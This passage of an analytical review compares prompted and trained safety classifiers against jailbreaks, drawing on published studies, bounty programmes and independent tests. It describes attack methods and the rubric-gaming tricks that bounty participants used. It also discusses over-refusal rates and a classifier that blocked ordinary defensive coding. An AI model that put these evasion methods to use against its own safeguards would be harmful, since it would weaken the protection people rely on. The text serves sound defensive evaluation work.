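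Brown and colleagues also claim that Llama Guard 2 did much worse on attacked answers than plain Llama 3, the model it was fine-tuned from. They suggest that fine-tuning made it more likely to misjudge unnatural-looking text. This would be important evidence against training, but the published numbers are unreliable here. Llama 3's scores on attacked text are identical to Llama 2's in all nine combinations of writer and view, although the two models' scores differ elsewhere, so one set is probably a copying error. Another table appears to give an attack success rate of 83% when Llama Guard 2 reads both sides of the exchange, but it could not have missed that many attacks and still had an F1 score of 84 in the same setting.

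The attacks that targeted both the model writing the answer and the checker give a more useful comparison. They placed a misleading string in either the request or the answer, and every checker in the table read both.

| Checker | Trained for the task? | String in the request: harmful answers written | String in the request: got past the checker | String in the answer: harmful answers written | String in the answer: got past the checker |
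|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No | 11% | 2% | 48% | 6% |
| Vicuna | No | 57% | 49% | 80% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | No | 57% | 1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | 72% | 12% | 44% | 28% |

When the attack string was in the request, Llama Guard 2 passed about one in six of the harmful answers it received, roughly the same share as Llama 2, while Vicuna passed most of them. When the string was in the answer, Llama Guard 2 passed nearly two-thirds and did worse than both prompted models. GPT-4 looks best in the first attack, but its test may have been easier. It received the same 57% of harmful answers as Vicuna, which suggests that the team reused a string aimed at Vicuna.

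These results show that some prompted models resist some attack strings found by search better than Llama Guard 2 does, and that the choice of prompted model can matter more than whether the checker was trained for the task. They don't show that prompting is better in general. All the attacks also relied on gibberish, which a developer could screen for separately.

### One forbidden subject and five kinds of attack

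In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower task, preventing a model from helping anyone build a bomb. The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic, were trying to solve the problem with a prompt. Three of them later took leading roles in the work on constitutional classifiers.

The CoT-4o checker was a prompted GPT-4o that read both the user's message and the answer. The system first converted the conversation to capital letters and enclosed it in randomly generated tags, to make it harder for text in the conversation to pass as an instruction to the checker. GPT-4o then worked through a checklist, including whether the user was attempting manipulation and whether the answer contained dangerous information. The system blocked the answer if any item was positive. It also blocked the answer if GPT-4o's reply did not follow the expected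 format, since this could mean that an attacker had taken control of the checker.

Wang and colleagues compared this with Llama Guard 2 and three classifiers from HarmBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defences. Two of the HarmBench classifiers were fine-tuned models and the third was another prompted GPT-4o. The team had people grade the answers because a defender could install an automated grader as the filter and get a perfect score, even if the grader made serious mistakes.

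The team also used an unusual measure. For each attack, they lowered the checker's threshold until it blocked every successful attempt, then calculated what share of ordinary requests it would refuse at that threshold. They considered the checker broken if that share was above 5%.

| Checker | Trained? | Reads | Existing jailbreaks | Automated rewriting | Hand-written request on an overlooked topic | Text written to mislead the checker | Searched strings |
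|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, full prompt | Yes | Request and answer | 0% | 6.45% | 18.26% | 36.52% | 23.47% |
| HarmBench, Mistral 7B | Yes | Answer | 0% | 0.35% | 96.39% | 30.68% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 13B | Yes | Answer | 0% | 0.25% | 6.08% | 65.09% | 30.56% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | No | Answer | 0% | 0% | 0.24% | 100% | Not tested |
| CoT-4o | No | Request and answer | 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

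CoT-4o withstood the four attacks that caused the most trouble for the others, but failed on the existing jailbreaks, which every trained classifier blocked. It missed only one attack out of 321. Because it gives a verdict without an adjustable score, the only way to fix that miss is to refuse everything, so the 100% figure makes the failure look worse than it was.

Only 6.5% of the existing jailbreaks got dangerous instructions from the unguarded model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the column is based on about 21 harmful answers. CoT-4o missed one of them, or about 5%. A checker that caught all 21 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 16%. The result shows a real weakness, because the jailbreak that got through did so consistently, but it is weak evidence about which checker would miss more attacks of this kind.

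The other columns favour CoT-4o in two ways. Its makers had improved its prompt after a public challenge to attack it, and one of the successful attacks there used the same overlooked topic as the third attack in the table. CoT-4o had therefore already been corrected for that weakness, while the other checkers had not. The team also used CoT-4o to help select the automated attacks on its rivals. They kept rewriting an attack until the rival labelled the exchange safe and CoT-4o labelled it unsafe, so an attack that both labelled safe would not have counted against the rival or revealed a weakness in CoT-4o.

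The most informative comparison is between the two GPT-4o checkers. Text written to mislead the checker completely defeated the HarmBench version, but CoT-4o still blocked it. Both used GPT-4o without training it for the task, so the difference came from the prompt, what the checker saw of the conversation, and the software around the model. A developer who tests one simple review prompt could badly underestimate what a prompted reviewer can do.

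Wang and colleagues blamed CoT-4o's remaining failure on the limits of writing prompts by hand, and suggested fine-tuning it. Anthropic's test two months later gave this suggestion some support, though it used different models and a different subject.

### A prompted model and a trained guard from the same base

A fair test of training would prompt one copy of a model and train another. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) came close in *STACK* by comparing Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model, with ShieldGemma, a guard that Google fine-tuned from the same base. They prompted Gemma 2 with written instructions and a few labelled examples. They also gave this prompt to Qwen3 8B, an open Alibaba model, and tested several other trained guards.

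Each guard checked both the inputs and the outputs of Qwen3-14B. To make the comparison fair, the team set the thresholds so that every system refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. They used three existing attack methods, none adapted to the guards. The team ran each method several times on a question and counted the attack as successful if any try produced an answer with the highest possible harm score. StrongREJECT contains harmful questions on a range of subjects, while ClearHarm contains only severely harmful questions with no obvious innocent use.

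| Questions and attack | No guard | Prompted Gemma 2 | Prompted Qwen3 | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, persuasive rewording | 65% | 12% | 33% | 24% | 57% | 41% |
| StrongREJECT, request hidden in a template | 76% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| StrongREJECT, random changes to the text | 25% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| ClearHarm, persuasive rewording | 99% | 0% | 1% | 13% | 84% | 64% |
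| ClearHarm, request hidden in a template | 100% | 0% | 9% | 1% | 28% | 100% |
| ClearHarm, random changes to the text | 62% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Prompted Gemma 2 beat ShieldGemma, Google's fine-tuned version of the same model, in every comparison, which is the clearest published result in favour of prompting. The fine-tuning was not needed for good performance on these tests, since the base model did better with a few hundred words of instructions. The largest differences were on persuasive rewording, in which an attacker presents a harmful request as something respectable, such as research.

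The prompt was well suited to catching that attack. It told the model to ignore any purpose the user gave and consider only whether the information could help someone cause harm. Its example of a harmful request also used an academic pretext. ShieldGemma had learned Google's definitions of harm from its training data, but it had no specific preparation for that pretext.

The same prompt worked less well with Qwen3, which let through more attacks than ShieldGemma in four of the six rows. Qwen3 is about the same size as Gemma 2, so the prompt alone doesn't explain Gemma 2's success. The Qwen3 checker is closer to self-review because it comes from the same family as the guarded model. Its weaker results might mean that related models share blind spots, but Gemma 2 may simply be better at this task.

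McKenzie and colleagues hid the user's request from every output check, so that an attack on the input check would not also affect the output check. This put some of the trained guards at a disadvantage, because they were designed to read both sides of a conversation but received the answer with the request left blank. That may explain part of the poor results for Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, although the input check still saw the request. Their weakness on ClearHarm is still worrying, because mistakes on those questions would matter most.

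McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the 15% refusal rate is too high for most products. It also allowed very low blocking thresholds. Prompted Gemma 2 blocked inputs that scored as little as 0.047 out of 1 and outputs that scored as little as 0.011. A realistic refusal rate would require higher thresholds, which would probably let some attacks through. In one published example, though, a persuasively worded request and its answer both scored above 0.99, so the system would have blocked them at almost any threshold.

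Prompted Gemma 2 had a perfect record on ClearHarm, but an attack built specifically against the whole system succeeded on 71% of the questions.

### Why the results disagree

In all four studies, the check that the researchers had built themselves performed best overall. This doesn't imply that anyone manipulated the results, since researchers naturally put more work into their own prompt or classifier than into a competitor's, and they know which attacks it has to handle. But it makes the number of studies favouring each side very weak evidence of which defence is better, and the differences between the tests are more informative.

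| Study | Best prompted checker | Trained checker | Trained for the tested subject? | How the team set the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Thresholds chosen on the test attacks, within false-positive limits |
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4 in most tests | Llama Guard 2 | No, it covers general harms | Safe or unsafe verdicts, with no common refusal rate |
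| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o with a checklist | Llama Guard 2 and two HarmBench classifiers | No, they cover general harms | Own prompt revised after earlier attacks |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | ShieldGemma and other open guards | No, they cover general harms | All thresholds set to refuse 15% of harmless requests |

The size of the checker explains only some of the disagreement. GPT-4o is much more capable than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter HarmBench classifiers, and Wang and colleagues credit that capability for the simple GPT-4o checker's success on the overlooked topic. But in Anthropic's test, the prompted model was larger than the trained classifier and performed worse. Size can't explain the result for Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma either, because both started from the same base model.

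The results line up better with whether the guard was trained for the subject being tested. Anthropic trained its classifiers on chemical weapons, using many of the disguises that appeared in the test, and they outperformed prompting. Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma were general products tested on questions and attacks that their developers had not chosen. A prompt has an advantage in that situation because its author can describe the exact task when the test is run. Prompting a good model may therefore well be better than installing a general guard unchanged, but a developer with the data to train for a particular danger has reason to expect more from training.

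A classifier trained on the right subject can still fail when attacks are disguised in new ways. Kramár and colleagues' probe for cyberattack requests beat a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash on existing jailbreaks but did worse than it on attacks rewritten as stories. The probe used the prompted model's own activations, so the test also compared the probe with a form of self-review.

The results also depended on what each checker could read. In Anthropic's test, the trained and prompted output checks both saw only the answer. This was fair to both, but it may have kept the prompted model from using the conversation to work out code names. Cunningham and colleagues later abandoned that arrangement for Anthropic's trained classifiers because attackers had exploited it. CoT-4o could read the whole exchange, unlike the HarmBench classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues withheld the request from guards that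 normally use it. A checker can therefore lose one of these comparisons because of where the researchers placed it in the system.

Finally, the tests differ in how much the researchers adjusted each side. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly improved their classifiers' training data and thresholds, but the zero-shot prompt they published is a single set of instructions. Wang and colleagues instead revised their own prompt after successful attacks and used existing classifiers unchanged. McKenzie and colleagues set thresholds most fairly of the four, because they used harmless requests rather than the test attacks. But they also wrote a prompt for the task and did not retrain ShieldGemma for it.

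## What bounty programmes and long red-teaming found

Most of the comparisons so far used attacks prepared in advance. Some developers also run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to break a system and report how they did it. Most of the detailed public results concern Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic set the rules of those programmes, graded the entries and chose what to publish.

### The first bounty programme

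Anthropic ran its first programme through HackerOne, which manages bounties. Of 800 applicants, Anthropic invited 405, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype input and output classifiers, and Anthropic described the system's design to them.

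Participants had two months to find a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its strategy got answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

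None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gave. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest, so the result depends heavily on which ten questions Anthropic chose.

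The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. Anthropic's logs recorded when queries arrived but not how long people spent preparing them. The team divided time into equal blocks and counted a participant as working during any block that contained a query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave a central estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If participants overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

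The central estimate works out to about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants. Some surely spent far more, but the total is mostly made up of many fairly short efforts, which may miss what one person would find in several weeks. The prototype was also much stricter than a commercial product could be, as its high refusal rate shows.

### How participants exploited the grading

Anthropic used rubrics to compare an attacker's answer with those of helpful-only models. For each question, a language model turned the helpful-only answers into a list of topics and typical phrases, and the grading model gave the attacker's answer a point for each item it contained. In one published example with 12 items, helpful-only answers averaged 9.2 points, so an attacker needed 5 to pass.

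This method measures how much of the expected content an answer mentions, and mentioning that content is easier than giving instructions that work. Participants exploited this in two ways. They replaced the harmful question with a vague or innocent one about a related technique, so that the answer used many of the same words as a dangerous one. They also asked for very long answers, which matched more items because they contained more text. One report reached the pass mark of 5 by combining the answers to four general questions, two of which earned no points. Another scored 8 with a single question that never mentioned the dangerous substance.

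Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mainly exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. After reading high-scoring reports by hand, they judged many of the answers much less useful than a helpful-only model's. The two redacted examples in the paper support this, but the judgement is the developer's, and outsiders have no other examples to check it against. A general answer could still be useful to someone who already knows which substance to apply it to.

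The payment rules may have made the classifiers look stronger under the stricter standard. Participants earned the money once an answer had half the detail of one from a helpful-only model, so they had little reason to seek more. The results therefore don't show how much detail they could have obtained if Anthropic had paid for it.

The one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak depended on the software fault that let answers continue after the output classifier had flagged them. It is reasonable to exclude that report when judging the classifiers alone, but the whole system still failed, because an attacker doesn't care which part lets the answer through. Cunningham and colleagues had similar trouble with later systems and advise developers to test the complete deployment, since bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks.

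### What each classifier contributed

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the programme's prompts to measure how much each part contributed. With safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest.

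These percentages are averages over all attempts, and most attempts in a bounty are failures made while developing a better attack. They also don't show what the output classifier would have stopped by itself, because the team doesn't report separate results for it.

Safety training alone stopped few of these attacks. Self-review relies on the same training but might still have caught some of them, since judging an answer is a different task from refusing a request. Sharma and colleagues do not report testing a self-reviewer on these prompts.

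### The public demo of February 2025

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version of the classifiers, which protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The demo had eight questions, arranged as levels, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer had passed. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. In its graph of the results, 339 is the number who passed the first question, so more people may have tried.

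Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days.

- The team of two used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.
- One person used a borderline method, which needed substantial changes for some questions and part of the answer typed in for the last one.
- Two people got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that Anthropic did not consider universal.

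On the third day, Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to finish and $20,000 to the first to finish with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four $55,000. That the system went unbroken for five days is slightly less impressive because there was no prize to attract serious effort for the first two.

Anthropic points out that the demo was easier to break than a real product because participants got quick feedback from the grader, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it properly would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

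Participants found no universal jailbreak in roughly 4,700 hours of the first programme and one in 3,700 hours of the demo. The difference is too small to show that the newer classifiers were weaker, even though they refused far fewer harmless requests. Both results are consistent with about one universal jailbreak in every several thousand hours of red-teaming.

### Whether partial jailbreaks should count

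Both programmes set participants the goal of finding a universal jailbreak. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to this goal on his blog on the day the demo opened. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because they were mainly concerned about people without expertise. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they would need reliable and detailed help with nearly all of them. The team illustrated this with a process of $N$ steps in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The 60% comes from the best participant's six answers out of ten. If every step requires a detailed answer and the steps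 are independent, the chance of getting all of them is

$$0.6^N,$$

which is about 0.6% for 10 steps and 0.004% for 20.

The team presents this calculation as an illustration, and its assumptions favour the defence. Real attackers can retry a question as often as they like, with a different method each time. The two people who finished the demo without a universal jailbreak still got all eight answers, just as the winning team did. The calculation also fits a novice much better than an expert who is missing only one step, for whom a narrow jailbreak could be enough. Willison's objection is therefore strong for skilled or patient attackers, but a universal jailbreak remains the greater danger because one person can find it and many others can use it.

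Anthropic has since adopted measures that give partial jailbreaks more weight. The 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues counts an attack as serious if it gets answers to six of eight questions. For cyberattacks, Anthropic published a draft scale in 2026 that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Assessors may raise the final grade, for example when a narrow technique reveals one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0, however many tasks it works on.

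### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues report human red-teaming of four classifier systems, each with a bounty programme based on eight questions about weapons. They compare serious breaks per query because the systems received different amounts of attention. The table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from their counts.

| System | Queries | Serious breaks | Breaks per million queries | 95% interval | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty participants |
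|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0 |

The intervals assume that breaks happen independently and at a constant rate, in which case their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of breaks is $\mu$, the probability of seeing exactly $k$ is

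$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

The production system had one break, so its upper limit is the value of $\mu$ at which the probability of seeing at most one break is 2.5%. Solving $e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)=0.025$ gives $\mu\approx 5.57$, or about 28 breaks per million queries. That is well above the 18.7 measured for the oldest system.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two systems directly. Together they had 14 serious breaks, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both had the same true rate, each break would have a 22% chance of falling to the production system. The probability that it would get one or none of the 14 is

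$$0.78^{14}+14(0.22)(0.78)^{13}\approx 0.15.$$

The production system's measured rate is just over a quarter of the oldest system's, which is encouraging, but one break is too few to establish an improvement. Even if the production system were no more robust than the oldest one, a gap this large in its favour would appear about 15% of the time.

There is somewhat better evidence that the three newer systems as a group improved on the oldest. They had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, and if all four systems had the same break rate, the oldest would do at least this badly about 4.5% of the time. All three newer designs judge answers together with their prompts, so the result fits the idea that this context helps. The evidence is only moderate, partly because the systems were grouped after the results were known. The data provide very little evidence about which of the three newer systems is best.

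These calculations understate the uncertainty. Breaks aren't independent, because a skilled person who finds one may quickly find several more. The effort behind each query also varies, since one participant may write each prompt with care while another sends thousands of small variations.

Anthropic also changed the programme between systems. For the last two, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their rubrics for practice. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail of an unguarded model, and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material and larger prize should have made attackers more effective, which would make the low rates for these systems more impressive. But the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered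 six or seven questions, which count as serious breaks.

The time needed to find a break varied widely. Participants estimated that the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each. The only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Serious breaks of the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the single break of the production system took 30. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system in total.

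Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts found some universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though the table shows none. Anthropic's public summary says that no red-teamer has yet discovered one for the production system. That doesn't rule one out, because the cascade's bounty participants also found none, in a programme with nearly three times as many queries, and experts still broke the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, for testing various versions, but they don't identify who found the cascade jailbreaks or report a similar expert test of the production system.

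### Government and independent tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of several developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but that some have become much harder to break. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025.

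This improvement doesn't extend to every subject. Xander Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes such gains to effort and investment, including separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. One would expect this gap, because a classifier trained to recognise biological weapons offers no protection on subjects outside its rules.

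Automated attacks also continue to improve. In February 2026, four months after Nasr and colleagues published their adaptive attacks, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Human experts can still jailbreak recent commercial models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps.

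FAR.AI compared four deployed models under identical conditions in July 2026. It broke known jailbreak techniques into components, recombined them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about weapons and cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, which is a less demanding standard than Anthropic's. It also estimates what it would cost an attacker to find one.

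| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks; $58 for an attack covering every domain tested |

The costs apply to an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools with little skill or effort. FAR.AI warns that experts could find many more jailbreaks, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. It also withheld some attacks. The two strongest models therefore resisted a broad set of largely familiar techniques, which is a weaker result than resisting experts who study one system closely.

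This is still the most useful independent comparison of deployed models, because every developer faced the same test. However, it measures complete sets of safeguards, including refusal training, filters and monitoring, so it can't show how much of Fable 5's resistance came from its classifiers, or whether a model protected by self-review could have done as well.

Counts of working jailbreaks are harder to interpret. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports results from 0DIN, which runs a jailbreak bounty and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The falling counts suggest progress against known attacks, but testing of Fable 5 ended early when Anthropic suspended access to the model.

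The count also depends on what qualifies as a jailbreak. When a researcher published a supposed jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals. Anthropic's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so overcoming a refusal doesn't turn them off. A developer might therefore dismiss a jailbreak that looks alarming in a screenshot. But this separation doesn't prove that the classifiers would have blocked a more dangerous request made in the same way.

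### No equivalent test of self-review

None of the self-review studies described earlier ran a bounty programme, and there may be no comparable programme for self-review. The studies took their attacks from fixed collections or automated searches. There is therefore no published figure for how many hours or queries skilled people need to break self-review, and we can't tell from the long red-teaming of classifiers which approach is more robust.

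Anthropic may have relevant evidence, because Sharma and colleagues mention in a footnote that they first had outside organisations and individuals red-team prompted classifiers. They give no results. They later preferred fine-tuned classifiers, which they say let them fix weaknesses systematically with less compute. This suggests that the prompted versions had disappointed them, although the lower compute requirement alone could explain the choice. Even full results would apply only indirectly to self-review, since a prompted classifier can be a different model from the one that wrote the answer.

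The nearest published equivalent is the public challenge to CoT-4o, Wang and colleagues' prompted checker, but it covered only one forbidden subject.

### Repairing a defence after a breach

Since no tested defence has proved unbreakable, it matters how quickly a developer can repair one. A good repair blocks the new attack and its close variants without blocking many harmless requests.

A prompted reviewer is the quickest defence to change. Its developer can add a warning about the new technique and deploy the revised prompt the same day, with no training data. But the effects of an edit are hard to predict. Just moving the question to the end of the prompt sharply reduced Llama 2's false alarms in Phute and colleagues' experiment, and a careless edit could increase them. The developer therefore has to retest the reviewer on both old attacks and harmless requests after every change. The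 warning may also cover only the version of the attack that the developer has seen.

Repairing a trained classifier takes more work, because the developer has to produce new examples, retrain the classifier and set its threshold again. Anthropic's synthetic data makes this faster than hand labelling. Training on many versions of an attack should also teach the classifier to recognise variants that nobody has written a rule for, though an attacker may still find one it misses.

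In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues study both kinds of repair. They begin with a small number of observed jailbreaks and have a language model write many variants of each, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. Automated red-teaming looks for attacks that are new and diverse, whereas this method deliberately stays close to attacks that people have already used. The variants can then improve a check on the user's input in several ways:

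- **Fine-tuning** trains the guard on the jailbreaks, their variants and harmless prompts.
- **An embedding classifier** converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, then trains a simple statistical model to separate attacks from harmless prompts.
- **Few-shot prompting** leaves the guard's weights alone. For each incoming prompt, it finds the five most similar stored attacks and shows them to the guard as examples.

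The few-shot method gives a prompted checker some of the benefits of new training data without retraining. It depends on finding relevant examples, so it may help little against an attack unlike any in the collection. All three methods check only the input. The researchers chose this because it adds little delay and lets users see the model's answer while it is being generated, but the methods can therefore miss attacks whose harm becomes clear only in the answer.

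In self-review, the reviewer and the writer use the same weights, so retraining the reviewer would also change the model that customers use for everything else. In practice, the developer can instead change the prompt, the examples or the surrounding software. The developer can retrain and replace a separate guard, or a probe with its own small set of weights, without changing the main model.

Retraining the main model may not work well. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried to remove harmful behaviour by training a model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. This was one of their reasons for building separate classifiers.

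Anthropic had to make a repair of this kind in June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

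The 18 days included negotiations and a review of the evidence, so retraining may have taken much less time. The 99% figure applies to the technique Anthropic was trying to block, and doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find another. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

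There is also some doubt whether the original behaviour needed fixing. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whose account Willison quotes, says the researchers gave Fable 5 code containing known or planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. She considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

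Anthropic's own account partly bears this out. It acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

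## Harmless requests refused by each approach

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the prototype in Anthropic's first bounty programme refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Nobody fully broke it in about 4,700 hours, but because it refused so much, this is weak evidence about how long a usable system would last.

### From 44% to a fraction of a percent

Most of those refusals were avoidable. The team trained a new version on the same weapons rules, with a longer list of harmless subjects, more kinds of disguise in the training data and recalibrated thresholds. The new version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic and still did better than the prototype on the replayed bounty attacks.

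The next system covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues later published refusal rates for the four systems they red-teamed, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | What the developer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty prototype | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Improved version, same rules | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | About 1.74% |
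| Chemical-weapons system | Refusals added in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Separate input and output classifiers, 2026 paper | Share of production queries refused | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Share of production queries refused | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Share of production queries refused | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | Share of production queries refused | 0.050% |

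The classifiers may have increased refusals even though Anthropic found the 0.38-point increase, or 19 conversations, not statistically significant. The paper's error bars treat the guarded and unguarded systems as separate samples, and with refusals this rare, two samples of 5,000 could differ by 19 through chance. But a classifier can only add refusals to those the model already makes. If the team scored both systems on the same conversations and answers, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, and the 95% interval for the underlying rate of added refusals runs from about 0.23% to 0.59%.

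### Why 0.38% and 0.073% are different measurements

Cunningham and colleagues compare their production system's 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% and call it substantially lower. The two figures don't count the same thing. The earlier one is a share of conversations, while the later ones are shares of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If every conversation had five queries and each had an independent 0.073% chance of a block, the share of conversations with at least one block would be

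$$1-(1-0.00073)^5\approx 0.36\%.$$

In this invented case, the change of unit explains nearly all of the difference between 0.073% and 0.38%. Real blocks probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the effect smaller. The systems also used different rules and thresholds and guarded different models, and people using Claude.ai in early 2025 may have made different requests from people using later models.

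The fall from 0.073% to 0.050%, about a third, is a better comparison because Cunningham and colleagues measured both rates as shares of queries. The production system refused more than the two systems immediately before it, but these differences are hard to interpret because the systems guarded different models. The team says the 0.050% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores live traffic without acting on it, but a chart of the four systems gives the measurement period as the first week after deployment.

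None of these production figures is strictly a false-positive rate. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals on harmless queries, but the 5,000 conversations were a random sample of traffic, and Sharma and colleagues do not report removing harmful ones. Live traffic includes some people who are seeking help with weapons or testing jailbreaks, and correctly blocking them also raises the flag rate. The flag rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of traffic that the classifiers wrongly block. The rate also leaves out harmless requests that the guarded model refuses by itself.

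### How the thresholds limit refusals

Sharma and colleagues had to choose the thresholds for the input and output classifiers together, because either classifier could block a conversation. If each classifier added refusals in 0.3% of conversations, the total increase would range from 0.3 percentage points, if they blocked the same conversations, to 0.6, if they blocked entirely different ones. The team's limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, so at 0.6 it would have to raise at least one threshold.

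The limits on single-turn conversations and on OR-Bench were looser. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), who built OR-Bench, give examples of requests that sound alarming but that a model should answer, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. A limit on such requests is useful because they are rare in ordinary traffic, so a classifier that reacted to alarming words could still have a low average refusal rate there.

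The search only had to stay within these limits. It would therefore choose a lower threshold that caught one more attack, despite the extra refusals, as long as all three limits were still met.

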